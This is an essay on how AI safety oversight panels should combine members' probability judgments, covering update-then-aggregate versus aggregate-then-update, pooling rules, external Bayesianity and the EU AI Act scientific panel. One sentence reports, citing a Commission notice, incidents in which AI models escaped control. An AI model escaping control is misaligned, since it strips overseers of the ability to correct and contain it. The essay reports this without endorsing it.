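# Should AI oversight committees update before or after aggregating judgments?

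## The two orders and the terms needed to compare them

Developers and regulators often ask a panel, rather than a single expert, to judge whether an AI system is safe. A panel is any group of human or AI evaluators whose separate judgments are combined into one; a committee is a human panel that an institution has formally set up. Statisticians and philosophers have studied for decades how to combine such judgments, usually with juries, climate experts or statistical studies in mind rather than AI. Part of their work concerns whether a panel should take in evidence that arrives while it is working before or after it combines its members' judgments.

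Suppose a panel of two reviewers must estimate the probability that a new AI model is dangerous in one specific way, such as being able to give real help to someone planning a cyberattack. Reviewer A puts the probability at 0.1 and Reviewer B at 0.5. The model is then tested, and the result is positive. The test gives a positive result with probability 0.9 if a model is dangerous in this way and 0.1 if it is not, so a positive result is nine times as probable if the model is dangerous. Both reviewers read the test report and accept these rates.

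The panel can now take the report into account before or after averaging. In update-then-aggregate, each reviewer revises their own figure in light of the report, and the secretary then averages the two revised figures. In aggregate-then-update, the secretary averages the original 0.1 and 0.5 and then revises that average in light of the report. Some ways of combining probabilities give the same answer in either order, but the ordinary average generally does not. A procedure is path-dependent when its verdict depends on the order of the steps as well as on what the members know.

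### Credences and evidence

The probability that a person or a model gives to a claim is a credence. A credence before some piece of evidence is a prior, and the credence after it is a posterior. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for getting from one to the other, is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A credence of 0.25 corresponds to odds of 0.25 to 0.75, or 1 to 3. In the odds form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, the rule is a single multiplication:

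posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive test result, that is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A third reader began with a credence of 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. The report multiplies those odds by 9, giving odds of 9 to 3, a credence of 0.75. If the model had tested negative, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, and the same reader would have dropped to odds of 1 to 27, a credence of about 0.04.

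The formula separates two things reviewers can disagree about, which are how probable the danger was before the report (the prior) and how strong the report is as evidence (the ratio). A and B disagree about the prior but agree about the ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that likelihoods are typically easier to establish and less subjective than the probability of the hypothesis itself, because experimenters can often measure them. For a test of AI models, measuring them means running the test on models whose danger is already known from other evidence. Without such a record, members have to guess the two rates and may guess differently. Members who revise separately can each use their own ratio, but a panel that combines its judgments first must also settle on one ratio for the whole group.

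### Pooling rules

A pooling rule is a formula that turns the members' credences into one group credence. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares three families of pooling rules. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Geometric pooling takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one. For a yes/no claim, this is the same as taking the weighted geometric mean of the odds. Multiplicative pooling, in its simplest version, multiplies the probabilities and rescales the products the same way.

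How much the pooling rules differ depends on the opinions being pooled. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who give credences of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 to the eradication of polio by 2030. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 0.50, geometric pooling 0.49 and multiplicative pooling 0.47, so the choice of rule hardly matters. But if all three give 0.7, linear and geometric pooling return 0.7, while multiplicative pooling returns 0.93. This increase makes sense only if each epidemiologist has a separate reason for confidence, so that the group holds more evidence than any one of them. If all three are relying on the same paper, multiplicative pooling counts it three times.

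A pooling rule satisfies external Bayesianity if updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after, whenever all members learn the same evidence and agree on its likelihoods.

### Timing and sharing

The question "Should the panel deliberate before it decides?" usually contains two questions, which differ in who has the evidence. Evidence is public if every member has it and private if only one member does. *A theory of Bayesian groups* (Dietrich, 2019) adds a middle category for evidence that several but not all members have.

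The running case is about when to update on public evidence. Both reviewers get the test report whichever order the secretary chooses, and the panel ends up with the same information, so any difference between the verdicts comes from the pooling rule.

In a second case, no report arrives, but Reviewer B has spent a week probing the model and has seen it do something alarming that Reviewer A doesn't know about. Whether B should tell A before the secretary combines their figures is a question about sharing, and the choice changes what the individual judgments are based on. If B says nothing, A's 0.1 goes into the average without that information. If B tells A, A's figure may change a lot, and both figures will then depend on the same observation, which may be mistaken. An argument about the timing of public evidence doesn't settle whether B should speak. A panel can consistently want its members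 to share what they know and also want a pooling rule that gives the same result whether public evidence is applied before or after pooling.

Dietrich's *Bayesian group belief* (2010) shows that members can get private evidence into the group figure without describing it, by reporting their prior and posterior credences. A reviewer who has moved from 0.2 to 0.5 has gone from odds of 1 to 4 to even odds, so their evidence multiplied the odds by four. This method could help a panel whose members have material they are not allowed to disclose, or hunches they cannot put into words, but it requires them to remember and honestly report what they thought beforehand.

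Discussion also conveys opinions, and an opinion may itself be evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew retell David Christensen's example of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Neither has private information about the bill, yet each learns from the other's answer that at least one of them has made a mistake. Philosophers disagree about how far each should move towards the other's answer. On the "equal weight" view, people who regard each other as equally reliable should give the two answers equal credence, while rival views allow a person whose reasoning was in fact sound to stick to their answer. When a panel member moves towards the others, an observer cannot tell whether they are making a reasonable allowance for error or herding, which means giving the answer others have given against one's own assessment of the evidence.

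### Four procedures

Put together, the choices about timing and sharing give four procedures that panels actually use or could use.

In the simplest procedure, each member reads the file and forms a view without contact with the others, and a formula then combines their views. If the file includes the test report, this is already update-then-aggregate. Software for grading AI models with other AI models mostly works this way. *Model Grading*, part of the manual for an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes panels in which each grader model grades independently and a grade wins only if more than half the panel returns it. A grader whose output the software cannot read loses its vote, but the threshold stays at more than half of the full panel. If one grader of three fails, the other two must therefore agree or the answer goes unscored. Microsoft's *Grader*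 documentation describes a similar panel that by default takes the mean of the judges' scores and compares it with a pass mark. Averaging scores is the same operation as linear pooling, although a quality score need not be a probability. Keeping judges apart does not guarantee that they err independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that panels of nine language models were worth about two independent votes.

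A panel can instead share, revise and then combine. Members exchange evidence or arguments, each reconsiders, and the panel then reaches a joint figure or verdict. Most people picture a committee meeting this way, though meetings often end in a negotiated consensus rather than the result of a formula. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested something similar with language models as jurors. Each juror first looked alone for faulty steps in a piece of reasoning, then all of them deliberated under a moderator towards a consensus. The experimenters kept the first-round judgments, so they could compare the consensus with a simple majority vote of the same jurors.

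Aggregate-then-update means combining the members' judgments and then revising the group figure. It is not obvious who should do the revising. Dietrich and List distinguish a compromise, which members accept only for the purpose of acting together, from a consensus, which they adopt as their own opinion. Each member can revise a consensus figure because each believes it. After a compromise, there may be no member who believes the figure, and revising it becomes a clerical task for a secretary or for the authority that receives the panel's advice.

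Finally, a panel can work in repeated rounds, in which members give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise. The best-known version is the Delphi method, in which the estimates are anonymous and are combined after the last round.

Real panels do not always fit one of these descriptions. The European Union's AI Act, its main law on AI, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members in June 2026. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs a simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60 votes. The regulation leaves procedural details to the panel's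 own rules, which must cover voting and may allow a "silence procedure", where a proposal passes unless someone objects in time. The majority requirement neither obliges members to confer before voting nor forbids it.

The same regulation creates private evidence by design. If the panel needs internal documents from a company, a rapporteur (the member who leads on a task) can ask for them once a third of the members have agreed. Only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, may see the documents. The panel could therefore vote on an alert that drew on documents three members had read and 57 had not. The 57 would have to decide how much to trust the other three without seeing their evidence.

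Evidence can also arrive after the vote. The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert and may ask for more information before deciding what to do. The panel can correct, modify or withdraw an alert it has sent. The regulation requires a majority to issue an alert but sets no voting rule for changing one. Unless the panel's own rules settle the matter, it is unclear whether new evidence sends the question back to all 60 members, which would be updating before aggregating, or leads the panel to amend its existing verdict, which would be updating after.

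It may not stay hypothetical for long. According to the European Commission's notice *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026), panel members helped draft the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models escaped control. Experts who have worked on the subject for years will presumably have views before the companies answer.

### What "better" can mean

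There are several standards for judging which order is better, and accuracy is the most natural. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and a common penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the distance. A group credence of 0.8 that a model is dangerous gets a penalty of 0.04 if the model is dangerous and 0.64 if it is not. A badly reasoned credence can be accurate by luck, so comparing two procedures takes many cases with known answers. Known answers are rare for judgments about dangerous AI, because a model that nobody misused may still have been dangerous. Tests of accuracy therefore tend to use questions with checkable answers, and a further argument is needed to show that the results apply to judgments about dangerous AI.

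Consistency over time is a separate requirement that the group's credence change with new evidence as a single rational person's would. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of a company whose products have injured people, and whose board is liable if its collective credence that this would happen was above some threshold. If the order of pooling and revising can push that credence over the threshold, the board's liability could depend on an arbitrary choice of method. A regulator who blocks the release of any model whose probability of danger exceeds a fixed threshold would face the same problem. Dietrich adds that a group that does not revise its credences by Bayes' rule can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

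Consistency by itself is easy to achieve, though. A panel that always adopts Reviewer A's credence and ignores everyone else's will get the same result in both orders, and will be exactly as accurate as Reviewer A.

The remaining standard is resistance to manipulation. Dietrich and List observe that if timing affects the result, someone who controls a piece of information can steer the group by choosing when to disclose it, and may well believe they are improving the outcome. In the running case, that person could be the model's developer, who had the test report first and could send it to the reviewers before they filed their figures or to the secretary afterwards. Members can also manipulate the result by exaggerating a credence to pull the average their way, or by speaking first and confidently in the hope that others will follow. A precaution against one of these tactics may not help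 with another. Keeping the reviewers apart prevents a confident first speaker from swaying the others, but it doesn't prevent exaggerated credences, and it also stops Reviewer B from telling Reviewer A what a week of probing found.

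## When the order makes no difference: theorems on combining probabilities

In the running case, Reviewers A and B start with credences of 0.1 and 0.5, and the positive test result multiplies their odds by 9. If the reviewers update before the secretary averages, A's odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a credence of 0.5, and B's rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a credence of 0.9. The average is 0.70. If the secretary averages first, the panel starts at 0.30, or odds of 3:7. Multiplying by 9 gives 27:7, a credence of about 0.79.

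Geometric pooling gives the same result in either order. The reviewers' original odds are 1/9 and 1, which have a geometric mean of 1/3. Multiplying this by the likelihood ratio of 9 gives pooled odds of 3, or a credence of 0.75. If the reviewers update first, their odds become 1 and 9, which also have a geometric mean of 3.

| Pooling rule and test result | Update, then aggregate | Aggregate, then update |
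|---|---|---|
| Linear, positive test | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Linear, negative test | 0.056 | 0.045 |
| Geometric, positive test | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Geometric, negative test | 0.036 | 0.036 |

With linear pooling, the panel reacts more strongly to the test if it averages first, whatever the result. This is true of any yes/no claim on which the members disagree, and the gap can be much wider than nine points. If Reviewer A had started at 0.01, the panel would have finished at 0.49 by revising first and at 0.75 by averaging first. The order would then have determined whether a regulator with a threshold of 0.5 released or blocked the model.

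### Why the likelihood ratio factors out

Write L for the likelihood ratio and a and b for the two reviewers' original odds. Under geometric pooling with equal weights, the pooled odds after both reviewers revise are

√(La × Lb) = L × √(ab)

The right-hand side is what the secretary gets by pooling first and then multiplying by L. For the ordinary average, write p and q for the reviewers' original probabilities. The average of the revised probabilities is

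½ × [Lp / (Lp + 1 − p) + Lq / (Lq + 1 − q)]

Here L can't come outside the bracket, because each reviewer's revision divides by a different quantity, which is proportional to the probability the reviewer gave to a positive result before seeing it. That probability was 0.18 for Reviewer A, who thought danger unlikely, and 0.50 for Reviewer B. Revising the average is the same as averaging the revised credences with weights proportional to these two probabilities, about 0.26 for A and 0.74 for B. Averaging first therefore gives more influence to the reviewer who found the result less surprising.

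Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that a decision-maker can have good reason to want such a shift. Yang also finds that the ordinary average gives the same answer in either order if the members agreed beforehand on how probable the evidence was. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) studies roughly this case, in which members already agree on the probabilities of the propositions they later learn. This exception doesn't apply to the two reviewers, because they accept the same error rates for the test and so could agree on the probability of a positive result only if they already agreed on the probability of danger.

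In the geometric calculation, if A's opinion has weight v and B's has weight w, the ratio is L raised to the power v + w, which equals L for every possible piece of evidence only if the weights sum to one. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) reaches the same condition by direct substitution, and notes that two equally weighted members must therefore each have a weight of one half. Multiplicative pooling gives each member a weight of one, so it applies the test report twice if the reviewers revise first and once if the secretary pools first. In the running case, it returns 0.90 in one order and 0.50 in the other.

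### External Bayesianity

Albert Madansky introduced external Bayesianity in a 1964 RAND memorandum, *Externally Bayesian Groups*. He considered a group rational if its decisions look, to an outsider, like those of a single person who follows Bayes' rule. An outsider who sees only the panel's published credence before and after the test report can check whether the odds rose by a factor of 9, as they do under geometric pooling. A panel that averages its members' credences again after the report goes from 0.30 to 0.70, which raises its odds by a factor of about 5.4, although every member accepts that the right factor is 9.

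Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, credit Christian Genest with the observation that an externally Bayesian group need not meet again once the data arrive. If an oversight panel has pooled its credences and dispersed, a secretary can update the pooled credence on a later test result and get exactly what a second meeting would have produced. Faria and Smith also recall Howard Raiffa's 1968 point that members of other groups may try to gain influence by insisting on pooling before or after updating. Members of an externally Bayesian group would gain no influence this way.

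Twenty years after Madansky, Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* showed that, under certain regularity conditions, geometric pooling with non-negative weights summing to one is the only externally Bayesian rule. (Statisticians usually call geometric pooling "logarithmic pooling" because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities.) *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, by Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), then described all the externally Bayesian rules and gave conditions under which the group's opinion must be proportional to a geometric average of the members' opinions.

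Faria and Smith set out the main formula from the 1986 paper. The group's probability for each possible value of the unknown quantity is a weighted geometric mean of the members' probabilities, multiplied by a factor that depends on the value but not on anyone's opinion, and then rescaled. The weights must sum to one, but some may be negative. The result requires at least four distinguishable possibilities. It also requires that, apart from the rescaling, the group's probability for a value depend only on that value and on the members' probabilities for it. Faria and Smith call this second condition strong and rather arbitrary. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that other externally Bayesian rules exist without this condition, but they have no simple structure.

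The additional factor could represent a margin of caution. Suppose the panel's charter requires the secretary to double the pooled odds of danger. In the running case, the doubled prior odds are 2 to 3, and the report raises them to 6 to 1. If the reviewers revise first, their pooled odds of 3 to 1 also double to 6 to 1. The panel is both cautious and externally Bayesian, but it no longer respects agreement, because two reviewers who both say 0.5 get a group credence of 0.67. Koliander and colleagues state that the factor drops out if the group must adopt any opinion that all its members share, which leaves ordinary geometric pooling.

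Later papers often shorten all this to the claim that geometric pooling is the only externally Bayesian rule. *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) makes this claim, as does *LLM-Prior* (2025), which presents a framework for eliciting and combining prior distributions with language models. *LLM-Prior* favors geometric pooling over averaging mainly because the order of pooling and updating then makes no difference. That reason is sound, but the uniqueness claim holds only under the conditions above, as the cautious panel shows.

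### Dietrich's theorems for public evidence

Dietrich proves two uniqueness results that use different conditions from the 1986 theorem and distinguish two kinds of public evidence. He represents opinions as credences over "worlds", which are mutually exclusive and complete ways things could be. A member learns an event when the evidence rules out some of these worlds. Other evidence rules out none and only makes some worlds more probable than others. In Dietrich's example, a group with credences about the weather hears a radio forecast of rain. The worlds describe the weather but not the forecast, so the group can't treat the forecast as an event and has to use its likelihood in each world.

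Both theorems rest on the same side conditions:

- There are at least three worlds, and a finite number of them in the main version.
- At least one world has a non-zero credence from every member.
- The rule is continuous, so a tiny change in a member's credences never makes the group's credences jump.
- The rule preserves indifference: if every member spreads their credence evenly over the worlds, so does the group.

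Under these conditions, updating on a public event before or after aggregating gives the same result for all weighted geometric rules with non-negative weights, at least one of them above zero, and for no other rules. The rules that give the same result in either order for any public likelihood are the weighted geometric rules whose weights sum to one.

The theorems differ because learning an event multiplies the credence in each surviving world by 1 and in each excluded world by 0 before rescaling. Weights that sum to two square these multipliers, which leaves them unchanged because 1 squared is 1 and 0 squared is 0. Squaring a likelihood of 0.9 gives 0.81, which changes the answer.

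Whether a test report counts as an event or a likelihood depends on what the panel has credences about. In the running case the reviewers have credences only about danger, so the report is a likelihood. Suppose the secretary instead asked each of them about four worlds, made by combining dangerous or harmless with a positive or negative test. A positive result would then be an event that rules out two of the four, and Dietrich's first theorem would allow weights of one each. With those weights, both orders give 0.90. But the panel's credence in danger was 0.10 before the report, so its odds have risen by a factor of 81. The pooled credences imply a test with a true positive rate of about 0.99 and a false positive rate of about 0.01, while both reviewers believe the rates are 0.9 and 0.1. The panel is consistent but still counts the report twice. With weights of one half, the pooled credences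 keep the rates the reviewers gave. Weights that sum to one are therefore the sensible choice for a panel whose members all read the same report, even where the theorem allows others.

The side conditions matter too. With only two worlds, a panel could also get the same answer in both orders by taking the ordinary average of the odds rather than of the probabilities, since a common multiplier factors out of that as well, or, with three members, by taking the median credence. Neither method extends consistently to three worlds. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak 2014), whose central theorem Dietrich's first result refines, explains why. If the order makes no difference, the group's ratio of credences between two worlds depends only on the members' ratios between the same two. But the group's ratios must also multiply consistently across worlds. Suppose one reviewer thinks a cyber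 danger as probable as no danger, and a biological danger three times as probable as a cyber danger. A colleague gives those ratios as 3 and 1. Both therefore think a biological danger three times as probable as no danger. Averaging each of the separate ratios gives 2 and 2, which multiply to 4 instead of 3. The geometric mean of 1 and 3 is √3, and √3 times √3 is 3. Russell and colleagues prove that if a continuous rule treats all worlds alike, only weighted geometric means make the ratios multiply consistently.

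The rule works only if there is at least one world to which every member gives a credence above zero. If A is certain that the model is harmless and B is certain that it is dangerous, the geometric mean is zero for both possibilities, and the two values cannot be rescaled to sum to one. Dietrich shows that a rule that handles such cases and still commutes with every public likelihood must always adopt the same member's credences. Even without total conflict, one expert can make a possibility impossible for the whole group, which Carvalho and colleagues list among the method's known limitations. If A alone gave danger a credence of zero, no later test result could raise the panel's credence in danger above zero.

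### A board that loses money for certain

Russell and colleagues use the example of a company board to show what can go wrong when a group averages its members' credences. The board of Acme Corp consists of two equal blocs, and all its members care only about the company's expected profit. One bloc gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance. The other bloc reverses these probabilities. Everyone agrees that the two outcomes are independent. The board bets according to its average credences, which it recalculates for each decision.

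A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both blocs put the chance of that at 5/9, so the average is also 5/9. The expected gain is about $560, and the board accepts. A year later the anvil factory fails. The stockbroker now offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails. One bloc puts the chance of that at 2/3 and the other at 1/3, so the average is 1/2. The expected gain is $500, and the board accepts again.

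Acme has now paid $38,000. If the balloons succeed, the first bet pays $37,000, and if they fail, the second one does. Either way the company loses $1,000. If the anvils had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered the opposite second bet, on the balloons succeeding, with the same result. A member acting alone would have avoided this guaranteed loss. Someone who doubted the balloons, for example, would buy the second bet if the anvils failed but refuse the opposite one if the anvils succeeded.

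Dietrich says that anyone who accepts the Bayesian approach should regard the failure to commute as "a death penalty for the averaging rule". The Acme example supports a narrower conclusion, because Acme loses by making one decision with an old average and the next with a new average that doesn't follow from the old one. If the board had averaged its credences in the four combinations of outcomes once, at the start, and then updated that average by Bayes' rule, it would have given the balloons a 4/9 chance of failing after learning that the anvils had failed. The second bet would then have been worth about $16,400 to the board, and it would have refused to pay $18,000. Russell and colleagues accept this remedy, and list an average of the members' original credences among the priors that a group could fix and then update. Their example is an argument for aggregate-then-update when a panel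 is determined to use ordinary averages and has a series of connected decisions to make.

Geometric pooling also protects Acme, by making it decline the first bet, which every board member favours. It gives each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4, so the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2 and the bet has a negative expected value. The board may not like this result, but it is hard to avoid. Russell and colleagues prove that, in a group of two, no rule can commute with updating, treat the members equally and also adopt every credence on which they agree. For larger groups, they prove the same of rules that treat all worlds alike.

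Acme's members want the same thing, but members of a safety panel may disagree about how bad a harmful release would be compared with a needless delay. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* extends the theory to groups whose members have different values. Under mild further conditions, the only rules that make such a group rational over time are those that average the members' values and pool their beliefs geometrically.

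### Judging one claim at a time

Panels usually like to take claims one at a time. To find the group's credence that a model is dangerous, the secretary combines the members' credences in that claim without considering what else they believe. Russell and colleagues show that a group working this way can't always get the same result whether it updates before or after combining credences, unless it lets one member decide everything.

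Their argument combines older theorems. If a rule commutes with updating, the group must give zero credence to any claim to which every member gives zero credence. Carl Wagner showed that, with at least three worlds, the only rules that meet this condition and treat each claim separately are weighted averages. A weighted average commutes only if one member has all the weight. Koliander and colleagues prove a matching result for continuous quantities. They find that giving one member all the weight meets ten of the twelve formal requirements they examine, and they take this as a warning against choosing a rule by counting the requirements it meets.

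The conflict would affect a safety panel. Suppose two reviewers both give a credence of 0.4 that a model is dangerous. One gives 0.36 to a cyber danger and 0.04 to a biological one, and the other gives the reverse. If the panel's form asks only whether the model is dangerous, geometric pooling returns 0.40. If the form lists the two dangers separately, pooling returns about 0.14 for each, or 0.29 in total. The reviewers' disagreement about the source of the danger lowers the group's figure by 11 points, even though they agree on how probable danger is. Averaging would return 0.40 on either form.

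A panel that adopts geometric pooling therefore has to fix its list of possibilities before it collects any credences, and accept that a different list could have produced a different verdict. Its verdict no longer depends on the order of the steps, but it does depend on how the question is worded, because whoever drafts the form chooses the list. Which dependence is worse varies with the panel's task. A panel that expects a stream of test results on one well-defined question gains a lot from external Bayesianity, but a panel that issues a single figure on a broad question like "is this model dangerous?" gains little from it and is more affected by the choice of list.

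### What the theorems assume

External Bayesianity covers only shared evidence with agreed likelihoods, but under geometric pooling the two orders can still match despite some disagreement about the likelihoods. Suppose Reviewer B distrusts the test and treats a positive result as only four times as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, while A still uses nine. A's revised odds are 1 and B's are 4, so the pooled odds are 2 to 1. If the secretary pools first, she gets the same answer only by multiplying the pooled prior odds of 1/3 by 6, the geometric mean of the two ratios. Koliander and colleagues prove that, under geometric pooling, the panel can always combine the members' likelihoods into a single one that makes the two orders agree, and that this combination does not depend on the members' priors. A secretary who instead uses the ratio in the test's manual will get a different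 result from members who revised their own odds.

The two orders can also agree on a wrong answer. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) stress in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the axioms describe formal properties of rules and do not determine which rule is right for reports produced in a given way. For two reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the formulas they consider give results from 0.55 to 0.86. They find that geometric pooling gives exactly the right probability when, for instance, both reports repeat the same evidence. Averaging is right when only one of two alternative assessments applies and nobody knows which.

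The members' weights must also stay the same before and after the evidence arrives. Faria and Smith recall Dennis Lindley's objection that this is perverse, because the evidence may show that some members are better judges than others. If only Reviewer B had seen the test report, geometric pooling would have multiplied the panel's odds by 3 instead of 9, because B has half the weight.

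## Private evidence and track records: reasons for the order to matter

External Bayesianity covers only evidence that every member has, and panels exist partly because different people find different things. Suppose Reviewers A and B both start at even odds that a model is dangerous. Each tests it alone and finds evidence that is four times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, so each reports a credence of 0.8. If the findings are independent, the panel should multiply its even odds by 4 twice, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or a credence of about 0.94. If A and B had instead read the same report of one such finding, the right credence would be 0.8.

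The secretary receives the same two numbers in both cases. Averaging and geometric pooling both give 0.8, which ignores one of the findings if there were two. Multiplicative pooling gives 0.94, which counts the report twice if there was only one. A secretary who averages can still get both cases right by aggregating first, averaging the original credences to get 0.5 and then updating once for each separate finding. To do this, the secretary has to know how many findings there are and how strong each one is.

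### One finding or two

Dietrich and List turn this into a requirement that a pooling rule give the same result whether one member updates on private evidence before pooling or the group updates on it afterwards. Multiplicative pooling meets the requirement because a likelihood ratio that multiplies one member's odds multiplies the group's odds by the same factor. Geometric pooling fails it because it scales the evidence down by the member's weight.

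Dietrich's *Bayesian group belief* requires the findings to be independent once we know whether the model is dangerous. A's finding makes danger more probable, and so makes it more probable that B will find something too, but the findings should have no other connection. Two reviewers who worked through the same published list of attacks would probably fail this test, since a quirk of the list could mislead them both.

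Simple multiplication also assumes that everyone started at even odds. Suppose two reviewers both began at 0.1, and each privately found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. Each is now at 0.5, or even odds. Multiplying their odds gives even odds again, although the group's evidence supports odds of 9 to 1. The general formula in *Bayesian group belief* multiplies the members' odds and then divides by the prior odds once for every member after the first. Depending on the prior, the group's credence can be higher or lower than the members' own. If two members with independent evidence are both at 0.7, the group should be at about 0.84 if they started at 0.5, but at about 0.38 if they started at 0.9, because both then found evidence against the claim.

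When members start from different credences, Dietrich and List suggest pooling the priors geometrically and multiplying the result by every member's likelihood ratio. If A started at 0.1 and B at 0.5, as in the running case, and each privately found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, the group's odds would be 1/3 × 4 × 4, a credence of about 0.84. Averaging their revised credences would give about 0.55.

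Most panels have both public and private evidence, and Dietrich proves that no pooling rule updates the group correctly on both when the evidence enters as a likelihood. Multiplicative pooling is the only rule that updates correctly on such private evidence and leaves the group indifferent when every member is. But it gives each member a weight of one, which is too large for public evidence of the same kind. The impossibility holds even without the requirements of continuity and indifference.

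After a negative test result, two reviewers and both pooling formulas can rate a model as probably safe even though the reviewers' combined evidence suggests it is probably unsafe. Suppose both reviewers start at even odds that the model is unsafe and read a report that divides those odds by 9, lowering their credence to 0.1. Each then privately finds something alarming, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and ends at odds of 4 to 9, a credence of 0.31. Their combined evidence supports odds of 16 to 9, a credence of 0.64. Geometric pooling gives 0.31 because it undercounts the private findings, and multiplicative pooling gives 0.16 because it counts the shared report twice.

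Dietrich's impossibility result applies only to evidence that enters as a likelihood. If the panel also had credences about the possible findings, any geometric rule that gives every member positive weight would handle public and private evidence alike. Dietrich concludes that groups can be fully Bayesian but not "semi-Bayesian", which would mean updating properly on things they have no credences about. Real panels nearly always lack credences about the findings, since, as Dietrich also notes, it is hard in practice to form group credences on more than a few claims.

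The theorem's other limit, which is more useful, is that it covers only rules that take nothing but the members' current credences. If each reviewer also gives a probability after reading the public report and before starting private work, the secretary can work out the ratio for each reviewer's private evidence and apply it once. In the example, both reviewers' interim figures are 0.1 and their final figures are 0.31, and the formula from *Bayesian group belief* gives 0.64. Evidence that some but not all members share needs a more complicated, recursive version of the formula. An example would be confidential documents that three of the 60 members of the EU's scientific panel had read.

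### Exchanging opinions instead of evidence

Interim figures do not always help. Suppose a model is safe if the model and its safety filter are the same version, and dangerous if the engineers have updated exactly one of them. Each update had an independent 50% chance of happening. Reviewer A knows whether the engineers updated the model, and Reviewer B knows whether they updated the filter. Neither fact alone changes the probability of danger, so both reviewers started at 0.5 and stayed there. Averaging, geometric pooling and multiplicative pooling all return 0.5, and the reviewers' earlier credences add no information because neither has changed. If the reviewers shared what they knew, the panel would know for certain whether the model is dangerous.

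The formula fails here because the facts don't meet its independence condition. They are independent at the outset, but if the model is dangerous, A's fact determines B's.

The reviewers also would not notice that anything was missing. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors must be equal, even if they rest on quite different information. (Common knowledge means that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.) A and B satisfy the theorem, but their agreement is not evidence that the panel has used what its members know.

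Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, show that people who keep announcing their credences and revising them in response do not always reach the credence they would have reached by exchanging their evidence. The process can also look deadlocked when it isn't. For any number of rounds, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting credences until the last round and then agree.

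They also show that the two kinds of exchange rarely lead to different results. With probability 1, a single step of their revision process takes the two people to the credence they would have reached by sharing evidence directly. The version example shows why the difference is so easily removed. Suppose the engineers had a 0.7 chance of updating the model and a 0.6 chance of updating the filter, and they updated both. A, who knows about the model, puts the danger at 0.4, the chance that the filter is out of date. A would have said 0.6 if the model had been old. B, who knows about the filter, says 0.3 and would have said 0.7 if the filter had been old. Anyone who knows the set-up can therefore infer both facts from the two credences and conclude that the model is safe.

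But a secretary who averages 0.4 and 0.3 gets 0.35. The figures contain the information, but extracting it takes someone who knows what each reviewer could have learned and how they would have responded. The figures must also be precise. If the chance of each update had been 0.51, the reviewers' credences would have been 0.49 or 0.51, and a form that rounded to the nearest ten percent would have erased the difference. Members of a real panel seldom know what their colleagues might have found, so a sentence about the evidence helps them much more than another round of numbers.

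### Weights that follow the predictions

The other reason for the order to matter arises even if all the evidence is public. In the running case, averaging first and then updating gave 0.79 instead of 0.70, because it moved weight from A to B. The derivation is short. Write e and f for the probabilities that A and B gave to a positive result before seeing it, and p′ and q′ for their revised credences in danger. A's original probability that the model is dangerous and tests positive was e × p′, and B's was f × q′. A secretary who averages the original opinions gets ½(ep′ + fq′) for that combination and ½(e + f) for a positive result. Updating means dividing the first by the second:

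(ep′ + fq′) / (e + f)

This is an average of the revised credences with weights proportional to e and f. In the running case, e is 0.18 and f is 0.50, so the weights are 0.26 for A and 0.74 for B. A negative result would have given A more weight (0.62, against 0.38 for B), because A had thought that result more probable than B did.

The shift follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the secretary believes that one of the two reviewers has the right credences, and that each is equally likely to be the one. A positive result is 0.50 / 0.18, or about 2.8, times as probable on B's view as on A's, so the odds in favor of B should rise to 2.8 to 1. For this secretary, averaging first is right, because averaging the revised credences with the old weights leaves out the test's evidence about which reviewer is right.

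One result reveals little about whose prior is better, however. A and B accept the same error rates for the test and differ only in their priors. Even if the panel repeated the test on this model many times, B's advantage could never exceed 5 to 1, the ratio of B's prior to A's. Results from different models can reveal much more. Suppose A gives each of ten unrelated models a 0.1 chance of being dangerous and B gives each a 0.5 chance. If five test positive, the record favors B by about 14 to 1. If only two do, it favors A by nearly 7 to 1.

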